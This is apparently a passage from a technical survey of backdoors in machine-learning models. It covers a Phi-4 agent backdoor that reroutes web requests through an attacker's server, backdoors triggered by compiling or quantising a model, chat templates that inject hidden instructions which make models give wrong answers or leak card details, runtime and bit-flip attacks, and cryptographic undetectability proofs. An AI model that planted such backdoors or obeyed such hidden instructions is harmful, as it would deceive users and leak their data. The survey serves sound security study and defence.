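Divyanshu (2026), in *Agentic ShadowLogic*, added logic to an ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4 that sends the agent's web requests through the attacker's server. The logic works as a machine with two states:

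| | Watching | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| What the added logic does | Checks each token that the model is about to write | Forces the next token of a stored text |
| What the model writes | Its own tokens | The attacker's part of a web address |
| What ends this state | The model is about to write a web address in a tool call | The stored text is complete |

The backdoor keeps three records in the cache: whether the model is inside a tool call, whether the backdoor is acting, and how much of the stored text it has written. While monitoring, it updates the first record whenever a tool call opens or closes. It starts acting if the model's most likely next token is the punctuation that follows "https" in a web address, the model is inside a tool call, and the backdoor is not already rewriting that address.

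To force a token, the backdoor raises its logit far above all the others. A small lead would be enough in an image classifier, where the highest score wins, but a language model often picks its next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Phi-4 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If the forced token led every other by 25, the others together would have a probability of at most

$$200{,}000 \times e^{-25} \approx 0.000003$$

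The backdoor in the post uses a much larger lead, so the attacker's part of the address comes out the same every time.

When that part is complete, the backdoor goes back to watching and the model writes the original destination after it. The tool then contacts the attacker's server, which records the request, fetches the page the user wanted and sends it back. The agent summarises the page as usual. Encryption gives no protection because the address in the tool call belongs to the attacker, and the agent has made a properly encrypted connection to it.

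In a second demonstration, the user asked the agent which address it had fetched. The attacker's server had added a hidden instruction to the returned page, telling the model not to reveal that address. The model gave the original address instead.

### How well the claims about agents hold up

Divyanshu shows that the attack can work, with a video, screenshots and entries from the attacker's server log. The post does not give the number of attempts, a success rate or a false-alarm rate. The fixed logic reliably produces the forced part of the address, but the model must then write the rest correctly. If it dropped or altered part of a long address, the request would fail, and repeated trials would be needed to measure how often that happens.

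The trigger may also fire in the wrong kind of tool call, because none of its three conditions checks which tool the agent is using. If the agent emails a link to a colleague or saves one in a file, the backdoor as described would rewrite that link too, and the colleague could see the attacker's address.

Another possible side effect comes from the cache, which the model needs for its own work. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, a 2025 study of cache-side vulnerabilities, warns that even small, structured changes to cached values can influence later predictions. *HijackKV* (2026) describes several attacks that make such changes on purpose, including *CacheTrap* (2025), which flips bits in a running model's cache to produce a chosen wrong answer. In the first Phi-3 backdoor, a side effect would hardly matter while the attacker's sentence replaces the model's output. Agentic ShadowLogic,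 however, keeps its records in the cache while the model writes its visible reply, and Divyanshu reports no test of whether they make the reply worse. The records also depend on the surrounding software returning the cache unchanged, so software that rounds cached values to save memory might damage them.

Divyanshu argues that the attack is dangerous because the user sees a normal reply while the agent sends a different request. The agent's operator can see more than the user, because the altered address must appear in plain text in the tool call for the tool to fetch it. Divyanshu acknowledges that the address is visible if the software displays tool-call inputs, but says that most systems do not show them to users. An operator who logs the calls can still find the address in the log. If the operator lets the agent contact only approved sites, the request would be blocked, and the resulting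 error would be a reason to check the log.

The backdoor is also easy to trigger, because it fires whenever the agent puts a web address in a tool call. A developer who inspected a single logged request during testing would find it. An attacker could make it harder to find by adding a condition so that it fired on only one request in a hundred, but would then collect far less data. A developer who inspected 20 requests would miss this version with a probability of $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent.

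The post probably overstates what the attacker could collect. Some web addresses contain a password or a temporary access key, and the attacker's server would capture those. Divyanshu writes that it could also capture credentials that a tool sends alongside the address, but a carefully built tool sends each credential only to the site it belongs to. Divyanshu also writes that an attacker could map a company's internal services and see what data flows through them. The requests would reveal the names of those services, but a server on the public internet usually cannot reach a page behind a company's firewall, so the request would fail and the user would notice.

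The rewriting bypasses defences against prompt injection because it needs no malicious text in the input. Divyanshu says the method bypasses them "entirely", but the second demonstration also relied on an ordinary prompt injection to hide the real address from a user who asked for it. A filter that checks fetched pages might catch that instruction.

The claim that the backdoor persists through fine-tuning is again based on Ring and Divyanshu's image network. The added operations should survive fine-tuning of the altered file, but developers usually fine-tune a model in a framework such as PyTorch and then export it to ONNX. If they started from Microsoft's original weights, the new export would not include operations that an attacker had added to someone else's ONNX file.

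Divyanshu also writes that the technique works on all tool-calling models with computational graphs, though the version in the post works only on ONNX variants of Phi-4. An attacker would have to adapt it to each model's vocabulary, tool-call format and cache. Weight backdoors can hijack agents without a saved graph. Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered model uploaded passwords through its tools, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A graph backdoor, however, gives the attacker exact control over the text without any training.

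### The response from ONNX and HiddenLayer's later work

Schulz and colleagues say they disclosed their method to the ONNX team. The maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly. In the August 2026 version of their security documentation (ONNX, 2026), they commit to reading untrusted model files without memory errors, protecting ONNX's own software packages from tampering, and stopping a model from opening files outside its folder. The documentation does not list altered model logic as a threat, and it explicitly places running an untrusted model in ONNX's reference software out of scope.

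ONNX provides a checker for model files, but only on a "best-effort basis", and it does not run automatically when a program loads a model. Running it would probably not detect HiddenLayer's backdoors, because they consist of operations that the format allows and that legitimate models also use. The maintainers' position is therefore reasonable, but it leaves the person who downloads a model to find out whether it contains a backdoor.

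Nobody outside HiddenLayer appears to have published a replication of the three language-model backdoors. The company's recent research has moved towards tokenizers, coding agents and the add-on instructions those agents load. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026) describes rerouting Phi-4's web requests by changing one entry in the tokenizer file, without changing the graph. That edit is far simpler than a two-state machine and also works on models whose files contain no graph. But it is cruder because it rewrites every web address the model produces, including those in the visible reply.

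## Experiments that tamper with the tools and files around a model

Divyanshu's tokenizer edit left the published weights and graph unchanged. Attackers can also act at later steps, between downloading a model and getting its answer. A developer may compile the model into code for a particular chip and round its weights to save memory. A chat template then formats each prompt, and a runtime executes the graph while the computer's memory holds the weights. Researchers have attacked each of these steps, and a careful check of the original file often finds nothing because the harmful behavior appears only at a later step.

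### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Clifford and colleagues built their ImpNet attack by modifying TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a trigger detector to the models it compiles. When the detector finds the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker has to control the compiler or publish compiled models. The researchers also consider an attacker who contributes the malicious code to an open-source compiler as support for a new chip.

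The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between successive uses of "and", which a skilled writer can hide in a natural passage. The researchers' example uses seven spacings of up to nine tokens each, which allows $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, patterns. They searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. A defender who knew the style of the trigger could try 4.8 million passages on a fast classifier. In an image, the attacker adjusts colour values by a single step within a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The three colour channels give 300 yes-or-no choices and $2^{300}$ patterns, which is too many for anyone to search.

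ImpNet worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, as one would expect of an exact rule. An audit of the training data, the weights or the architecture would miss the backdoor, because the compiler adds it afterwards. A valid signature on the compiled file shows only who released it. The compiled code does contain the detector, but in one language model it took up about 600 lines of a 12,000-line function, and Clifford and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find without prior knowledge of the attack. Compressing the image or adding slight noise would probably destroy this version of the image trigger, though they expect an attacker could design a sturdier one.

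### An honest compiler and a dishonest model

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with unmodified compilers. The attacker only publishes a model, and the victim activates the backdoor by compiling it.

The attack exploits rounding errors. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Compilers merge and reorder operations to make a model faster, which changes its outputs a little. Chen and colleagues measured these changes for TVM, PyTorch's compiler and ONNX Runtime. On 100 random inputs per model, the differences were always below one millionth and never changed the predicted class.

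To turn such a tiny difference into a backdoor, the attacker first designs a trigger that pushes some values early in the network above anything that clean images produce. The attacker then sets a threshold between the value that the original network computes for a triggered image and the value that the compiled one computes. Suppose these are 0.5000001 and 0.5000003, and the threshold is 0.5000002. The network subtracts the threshold and applies ReLU:

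$$\text{ReLU}(0.5000001-0.5000002)=0$$
$$\text{ReLU}(0.5000003-0.5000002)=0.0000001$$

If later layers multiply the result by ten million, the original network gets 0 and the compiled one gets 1, a large enough difference to change the answer. Real values vary from image to image, so the researchers search for thresholds that separate most of these values. They then fine-tune the later layers to answer correctly unless a triggered image passes through the compiled version.

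The experiments covered six models on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger succeeded no more often than random guessing, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the compiled models agreed with the originals on every clean test image. Even a defender who knew the trigger could see no effect when trying it on the original file, so tests have to use the compiled model. Knowing which compiler the victim will use helps the attacker, but attacks prepared for one compiler also transferred to others.

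Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. They looked for inputs on which the two highest logits are nearly equal, so that a rounding error determines the answer. Nobody planted these weaknesses, which makes them closer to adversarial examples than to backdoors.

### Weights that turn harmful when rounded

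Quantisation changes the weights far more than compilation changes a model's outputs. Developers of language models usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers then publish smaller versions that use a few bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on "k-quants", a popular family of rounding methods for GGUF files. The attacker publishes the full-precision model and leaves the rounding to other people, but has to know which methods they are likely to use.

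An attacker can choose the toy classifier's weights so that its behaviour changes only when somebody rounds them. In this example, quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, and the attacker publishes the weights in the first row below. The logits are for the usual cat image, (0.8, 0.3, 0.2).

| Version | Cat weights | Dog weights | Cat logit | Dog logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
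| Published | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 1.6, 1.6, 0 | 2.28 | 1.76 | Cat |
| Rounded | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | Dog |

In the published version, the cat logit minus the dog logit is $0.8x_1-0.4x_2$. This is 0.4 times the difference in the original classifier, $2x_1-x_2$, so the two models classify every image the same way. After rounding, the difference is $-x_2$, so the model outputs "dog" whenever the second pixel is not completely dark.

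To find such weights, an attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Here the first cat weight can be anything between 1.5 and 2.5. The attacker then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range.

K-quants make the second step harder because they fit the spacing of the rounded values to each small block of weights. Moving one weight can change how its neighbours round, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues instead let each weight move only towards its rounded value, and froze the weights with the most influence on the spacing. About 80 per cent of the rounded values stayed the same, which was enough for the attack to work.

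The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B with a common 4-bit format. They trained a separate model for each row.

| Behaviour | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's in its answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The altered model wrote safer code than the original at full precision, so a cautious developer might prefer it. A single altered model could also target nine GGUF formats at once. After rounding to these formats, between 11 and 44 per cent of its code was free of detected vulnerabilities. In another test, on four small chat models, rounding raised the success rate of jailbreaks from at most 14.7 per cent to between 75 and 94 per cent.

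Any test of the full-precision file would miss this attack. But rounding is the trigger, so the rounded model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, and a developer who tests the version that will run should notice quickly. An attacker could make detection harder by also requiring a trigger in the prompt.

Adding random noise to the weights before rounding moves many of them out of their prepared ranges. The right amount of noise restored the code's original level of security, but that amount differed tenfold between two models, and too much noise made the models worse. The attack also worked unevenly with other rounding methods. With one called GPTQ, the share of secure code from a smaller model fell from 96.0 to 42.6 per cent, but the brand name appeared in only 1.1 per cent of answers.

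### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates in GGUF files. The new lines look for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message and, if they find it, place a hidden instruction $\pi$ ahead of the operator's own instructions. In the general formula for a backdoor, the attacker's behaviour $g$ is then the original model with a longer prompt:

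$$g(x) = f(\pi + x)$$

The attacker only has to download a model, replace its template and upload the copy.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, and with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effects of the template and the phrase. In the main test they asked 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to make plausible errors. Average accuracy was 89.6 per cent with neither the altered template nor the trigger, and 14.8 per cent with both. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The errors were hard to spot. For example, a model with the altered template said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a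 priest.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. They did so in 90 per cent of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was inside a hidden comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The paper's summary reports success rates above 80 per cent, which excludes the encoded version.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on agents. A shopping agent with an altered template sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four runs that reached the checkout, and then completed the purchase normally. Four runs are too few to estimate a success rate. On AgentDojo, a larger set of tests for agents, the attacker's instruction succeeded in 61 per cent of triggered cases with Mistral-8B, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Defences against prompt injection mostly made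 little difference because they do not check the template. On another set of tests, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent failed all its ordinary tasks with that defence in place.

The altered template does not change the model itself, so these results mainly measure how well a model follows instructions. The researchers therefore warn that more capable models may be easier to exploit this way.

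The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans for malware, unsafe loading code, suspicious model formats and vulnerable program files raised no warning. The harmful part of the template is an English sentence, which those scans do not look for, and a check of the weights or graph would miss it too. Comparing the template with the original developer's version would reveal the extra lines, but it would also flag harmless changes, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. The problem may still be manageable, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, few enough for people to read. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

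### Random numbers chosen in advance

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. With a deterministic method of removing the noise, the picture depends only on the weights $\theta$, the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$:

$$x = f_\theta(z, c)$$

In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), You, Zheng and colleagues replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns the attacker's choice, $z^*$. The attacker has to get code onto the victim's machine, for example through a malicious software package. The weights stay bit-for-bit identical to the official release, so neither a checksum of the model file nor an analysis of the weights would detect the attack.

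In 100 trials, the generator produced an exact copy of the attacker's picture when the user typed the prompt for which the attacker had prepared the noise. This follows from the formula, because the same weights, noise and prompt always give the same picture. With other prompts, the result only partly resembled the attacker's picture. It scored between 0.22 and 0.28 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for pictures made from unrelated noise. The paper's claim that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt" is therefore true only of this weaker effect.

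You et al. also call the attack "inherently undetectable", but a user who asked for two pictures from one prompt would get the same picture twice, which would immediately look odd. An attacker could avoid this by interfering only occasionally. An attacker who can replace a library function could often replace the finished picture too, so the method is useful mainly because it is inconspicuous.

As a defence, the researchers passed random numbers from a quantum device directly to the image generator as noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, average similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.18. The defence works because it bypasses the compromised function, so an ordinary random number generator that the attacker hadn't touched should work as well.

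### A runtime that amplifies one poisoned image

ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models in the ONNX format, accepts third-party extensions, which often make it faster or add support for new chips. Some extensions can read and change a model's numbers in memory. *(A)iSpy* describes a malicious extension that does this during training. The attacker must persuade a developer to install it, perhaps by giving it a name similar to a legitimate package's, and must also slip a poisoned image into the training data.

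The poisoned image has an ordinary trigger and a faint noise pattern $n$ that the extension recognises. For every training image $x$, the extension computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{x \cdot n}{n \cdot n}$$

An ordinary image has no particular relation to the pattern, so its score is close to zero. Adding the pattern at strength $\alpha$ raises the score by exactly $\alpha$. Because the calculation uses every pixel, it tolerates some damage to the image. After random cropping and colour changes, the extension still recognised 92 to 96 per cent of the marked images.

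When the extension finds an image with the pattern, it removes the pattern, repeats the image in 200 later batches and multiplies its effect on the weights by five. According to the researchers, this raises the influence of one image from 0.02 to 20 per cent of the training data. Those figures look ten times too high for CIFAR-10, where one of the 50,000 training images is 0.002 per cent of the data.

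With a single poisoned image and a visible square as the trigger, the attack still succeeded on 97.2 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 92.9 per cent of triggered ImageNet images. Without the extension, the rates were 0.3 and 0.1 per cent. Two filters for poisoned data found almost all the poisoned images when these made up 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10, but neither found the poisoned image when there was only one.

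The exported ONNX graphs of the clean and attacked models each had 49 nodes, and both files were 42.65 megabytes. A tool that lists the operations or compares file sizes would show no difference. The weights do differ, because the extension interfered with training. This makes it a weight backdoor, so a test for weight backdoors could in principle detect it. Comparing checksums would not help, since two untampered training runs also tend to produce different weights.

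Another version of the attack leaves the model file unchanged. As the model runs, the extension looks for the trigger in each input and raises the logit of the attacker's class. No check of the file can find this backdoor, because it exists only in the runtime. The trigger detector recognised 96 to 98 per cent of triggered images but also fired on 1 to 3 per cent of clean ones. These false positives could expose the attack, because a developer who ran the same file in an untouched runtime would see different answers on those images.

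### Bits flipped in memory

While a model runs, its weights are stored as bits in the computer's memory, where an attacker can change them without altering the model file. An attack called Rowhammer does this by accessing one row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker needs to run code on the same machine, or otherwise reach its memory, and must know which bits to flip.

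Flipping one bit is enough to plant a backdoor in the toy classifier. The dog row's weight for the third pixel is 0, which the standard 32-bit format stores as 32 zeros. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets a number's size, changes this weight to 2. The image with the fully bright third pixel then scores 3.4 for "dog" and 2.7 for "cat", so the trigger works. The original cat image scores 1.8 for "dog" and keeps its correct label.

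Large networks are much harder to target, and the experiments in *(A)iSpy* aimed to ruin models rather than add backdoors. The malicious extension used information from the last three epochs of training to choose 25 important weights, then flipped each one's sign bit in software, which avoids the physical difficulty of Rowhammer. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 89.0 to 0.5 per cent. The paper also cites *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), which used Rowhammer on compiled models and severely reduced their accuracy. Operators would soon notice such a collapse. CacheTrap is closer to a backdoor because it makes the model give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen.

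A cryptographic checksum changes completely if a single bit in the model file does, so it would catch even the few flips that *(A)iSpy* suggests would escape integrity checks. Flips made only in memory would escape, because the checksum is computed from the copy on disk, not the one running. Reloading the model from disk would undo them.

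## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

The attacks described so far escaped the tests that researchers tried, but a better test might catch them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. It compares an honest training procedure, which returns an ordinary classifier, with an attacker's procedure, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input.

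Imagine a referee who flips a fair coin, runs one of the two procedures depending on the result, and gives the classifier to a tester. The tester has to say which procedure produced it. The tester's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = |\,2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1\,|$$

A tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.02. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter $n$, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. The tester may know the attacker's method, but not the key.

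A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. A white-box tester also gets the architecture and every weight, so white-box undetectability is much harder to achieve. Both kinds of tester could detect the toy classifier's graph backdoor, since a few queries with the third pixel fully lit would expose it, as would inspecting the graph.

Undetectability is always defined by comparison with models produced by an honest training procedure. If nobody uses that procedure in practice, the proof has little relevance to the models people download.

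### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a branch to any existing classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The branch fires if every group meets its condition. A given input does this with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in $10^{30}$ for 100 groups. The attacker can make the branch fire on any input by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the model can find the secret bits and do the same.

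Digital signatures solve this problem. A signature scheme has a private key that signs messages and a public key that checks signatures but can't create them. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $s$:

$$f'(m,s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(m,s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

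In the researchers' example, a dishonest company trains a loan classifier for a bank. It then charges applicants to learn which small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, will guarantee approval.

The proof uses the fact that the original and altered models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found a difference without the private key would have forged a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, no efficient tester without the key can find a query that the two models answer differently. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on them.

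Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Past triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones. But a reader can see that the model checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this. They showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which might look more natural, but they did not prove that it would fool an inspector. If an attacker builds the checker from extra operations, it is a graph backdoor, like the logic-gate detectors of Langford and colleagues, and someone who reads the graph can delete the checker's branch without learning the trigger.

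Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the checker, because ordinary data contains no valid signatures to activate it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can protect an entire network from gradient descent, the usual method of training, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no change, which would be suspicious. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) later applied the signature construction to image classifiers.

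### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The second construction resists white-box testers, but only for models that use random features. In the main version, called random Fourier features, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

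The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws every $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. This reverses the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, with two features of 0.8 and −0.2 and weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38. After the attacker adds $k$, the features are −0.8 and 0.2 and the sum is −0.38.

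Along $k$, the vectors $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". To anyone who doesn't know that direction, the vectors look like an ordinary round cloud of random points. Telling the two apart is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to this problem would let quantum computers solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that these lattice problems are hard.

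The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. If a tester could recognise the backdoored classifiers, someone with a set of vectors of unknown origin could train output weights on them in the normal way, give the result to the tester, and learn from the verdict whether the vectors were pancakes. Telling this is assumed to be infeasible.

The attacker runs the agreed training on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A client could demand a proof that the training ran correctly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also supplied or checked the random numbers. However, the trigger is the same vector every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the key.

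Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). With 64-number inputs and 1,200 features, the backdoored model was 68.8 per cent accurate, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The key changed 86.9 per cent of the answers, and a better choice of one parameter raised this to over 99 per cent. The researchers found no difference between the models in six statistical checks, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that detection is hard at such small sizes.

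In their control experiment, a random fake key changed 48.9 per cent of the answers. This is a weakness because, if each attempt worked independently, someone without the real key could try three random keys and change the answer at least once about 87 per cent of the time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a similar problem in theory, where an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the one who has it.

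Bogdanov and colleagues designed a different kind of backdoor, which provably gives its owner an advantage. The network's first layer is a fixed matrix $A$ of random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values. The attacker picks a vector $z$ of 1s and −1s and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Any input $x$ then produces nearly the same output as $x+z$, so the attacker can make two different inputs look alike. For example, if one row of $A$ is (0.5, 1.2, 0.7), the vector (1, −1, 1) gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. Anyone could find this vector by trying all eight possibilities, but finding such a vector for a large matrix is as hard as the lattice problems.

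Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ against this backdoor, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses its input a hundredfold, the advantage is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The theorem does not cover most image and language models, because they train their first layer.

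### Sparse secrets in trained image classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box proofs to image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Their attack edits only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before it. For each neuron it edits, it replaces the incoming weights $w$ with

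$$\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every weight, $s$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, drawn separately for each neuron. Ordinary images produce almost no signal along $s$, so the last term hardly changes the network's output on them. The attacker optimises a faint pattern that makes the earlier layers produce a strong signal along $s$. The edited neurons pass the signal on, and the last layer turns it into a high logit for the attacker's class.

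The noise $\eta$ is there only for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the noise but not the secret direction. After subtracting the original weights and dividing by $\tau$, the tester has to decide between two distributions:

$$N(0, I) \quad\text{or}\quad N(0,\; I + \theta s s^{\top}), \qquad \theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$$

The random vectors spread equally in all directions in the first, but slightly more along $s$ in the second. Detecting this difference is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), and researchers believe it is infeasible if $\theta$ is small enough and $s$ has at most about $\sqrt{d}$ non-zero entries out of $d$. In a layer with 512 inputs, that allows 22 non-zero entries, which can occupy about $10^{38}$ sets of positions. The belief rests on the planted clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of mutually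 connected points in a large random network.

The proof again shows that a successful tester could be used to solve the hard problem. Someone with sparse PCA samples could multiply them by $\tau$, add them to the weights of a clean model and run the tester on the result. The guarantee is weaker than for random Fourier features, because the proof shows only that the tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, not how fast.

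Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three architectures and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German road signs). Each cell gives the clean accuracy before and after the attack, then the attack success rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2 → 74.1%; 99.5% | 91.1 → 85.2%; 75.5% | 88.7 → 80.8%; 75.0% |
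| ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3%; 93.5% | 94.3 → 85.2%; 80.4% | 94.4 → 87.4%; 60.8% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5 → 97.3%; 99.6% | 96.9 → 95.5%; 95.5% | 98.0 → 97.6%; 70.8% |

Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But on CIFAR-10, the reference ResNet-18 kept its accuracy of 86.8 per cent, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3. A tester with enough labelled photographs could usually tell them apart by measuring accuracy, which the rules of the game allow. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't hold for these particular models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes ever wider layers and relies on conditions that real networks meet only approximately. The Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so it comes much closer to undetectability.

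After 20 epochs of fine-tuning the edited layers on a small clean sample, the attack still worked more than 99 per cent of the time on two of the three CIFAR-10 models, but its success rate on the small road-sign network had fallen from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference model still behaves like the original, so a sound detector must not flag it. That is a fair requirement for a detector, but a cautious buyer who noticed unexplained noise in the last layers could still reject the model. Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by amplifying a direction that the trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested this backdoor on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, but only conjecture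 that it is undetectable.

### Cryptographic backdoors in transformers

In 2024, Draguns and co-workers built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models to create backdoors they call "unelicitable". According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient tester can find an input that triggers such a backdoor, even with access to all the weights. Trying to provoke the bad behaviour with clever prompts would therefore fail. The construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector with access to the weights might still see the backdoor, but an attacker may not mind as long as nobody can trigger it to learn what it does.

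*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves white-box undetectability using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The method converts a network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use and that the honest models in the comparison must be obfuscated too. An obfuscated network would look very strange on a public repository today, with or without a backdoor.

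| Construction | What the tester sees | What the proof rules out | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Answers only | Detection | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features | Everything | Detection | One hidden layer of random cosines |
| Fixed random first layer | Everything | More than a small advantage | Deep networks with such a layer |
| Sparse secrets | Everything | Telling the model from a noisy clean copy | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers |
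| Cryptographic transformer | Everything | Finding a trigger | Transformers with built-in cryptographic functions |
| Obfuscated network | Everything | Detection | Networks that are obfuscated even when honest |

No row covers white-box detection in a language model trained in the usual way. The proofs require an exact description of how weights without a backdoor would be distributed, and nobody has one for a large trained model. A proof for random cosines therefore does not apply to Llama or Phi-3, where backdoors may be easy or hard to find for other reasons.

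### Why poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic secret

All the constructions in the table require the attacker to control the weights, the architecture or the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy. Suppose that training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger. A defender with 10,000 similar examples can train a model to recognise it in the same way. If the trigger rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model could not have learned it either.

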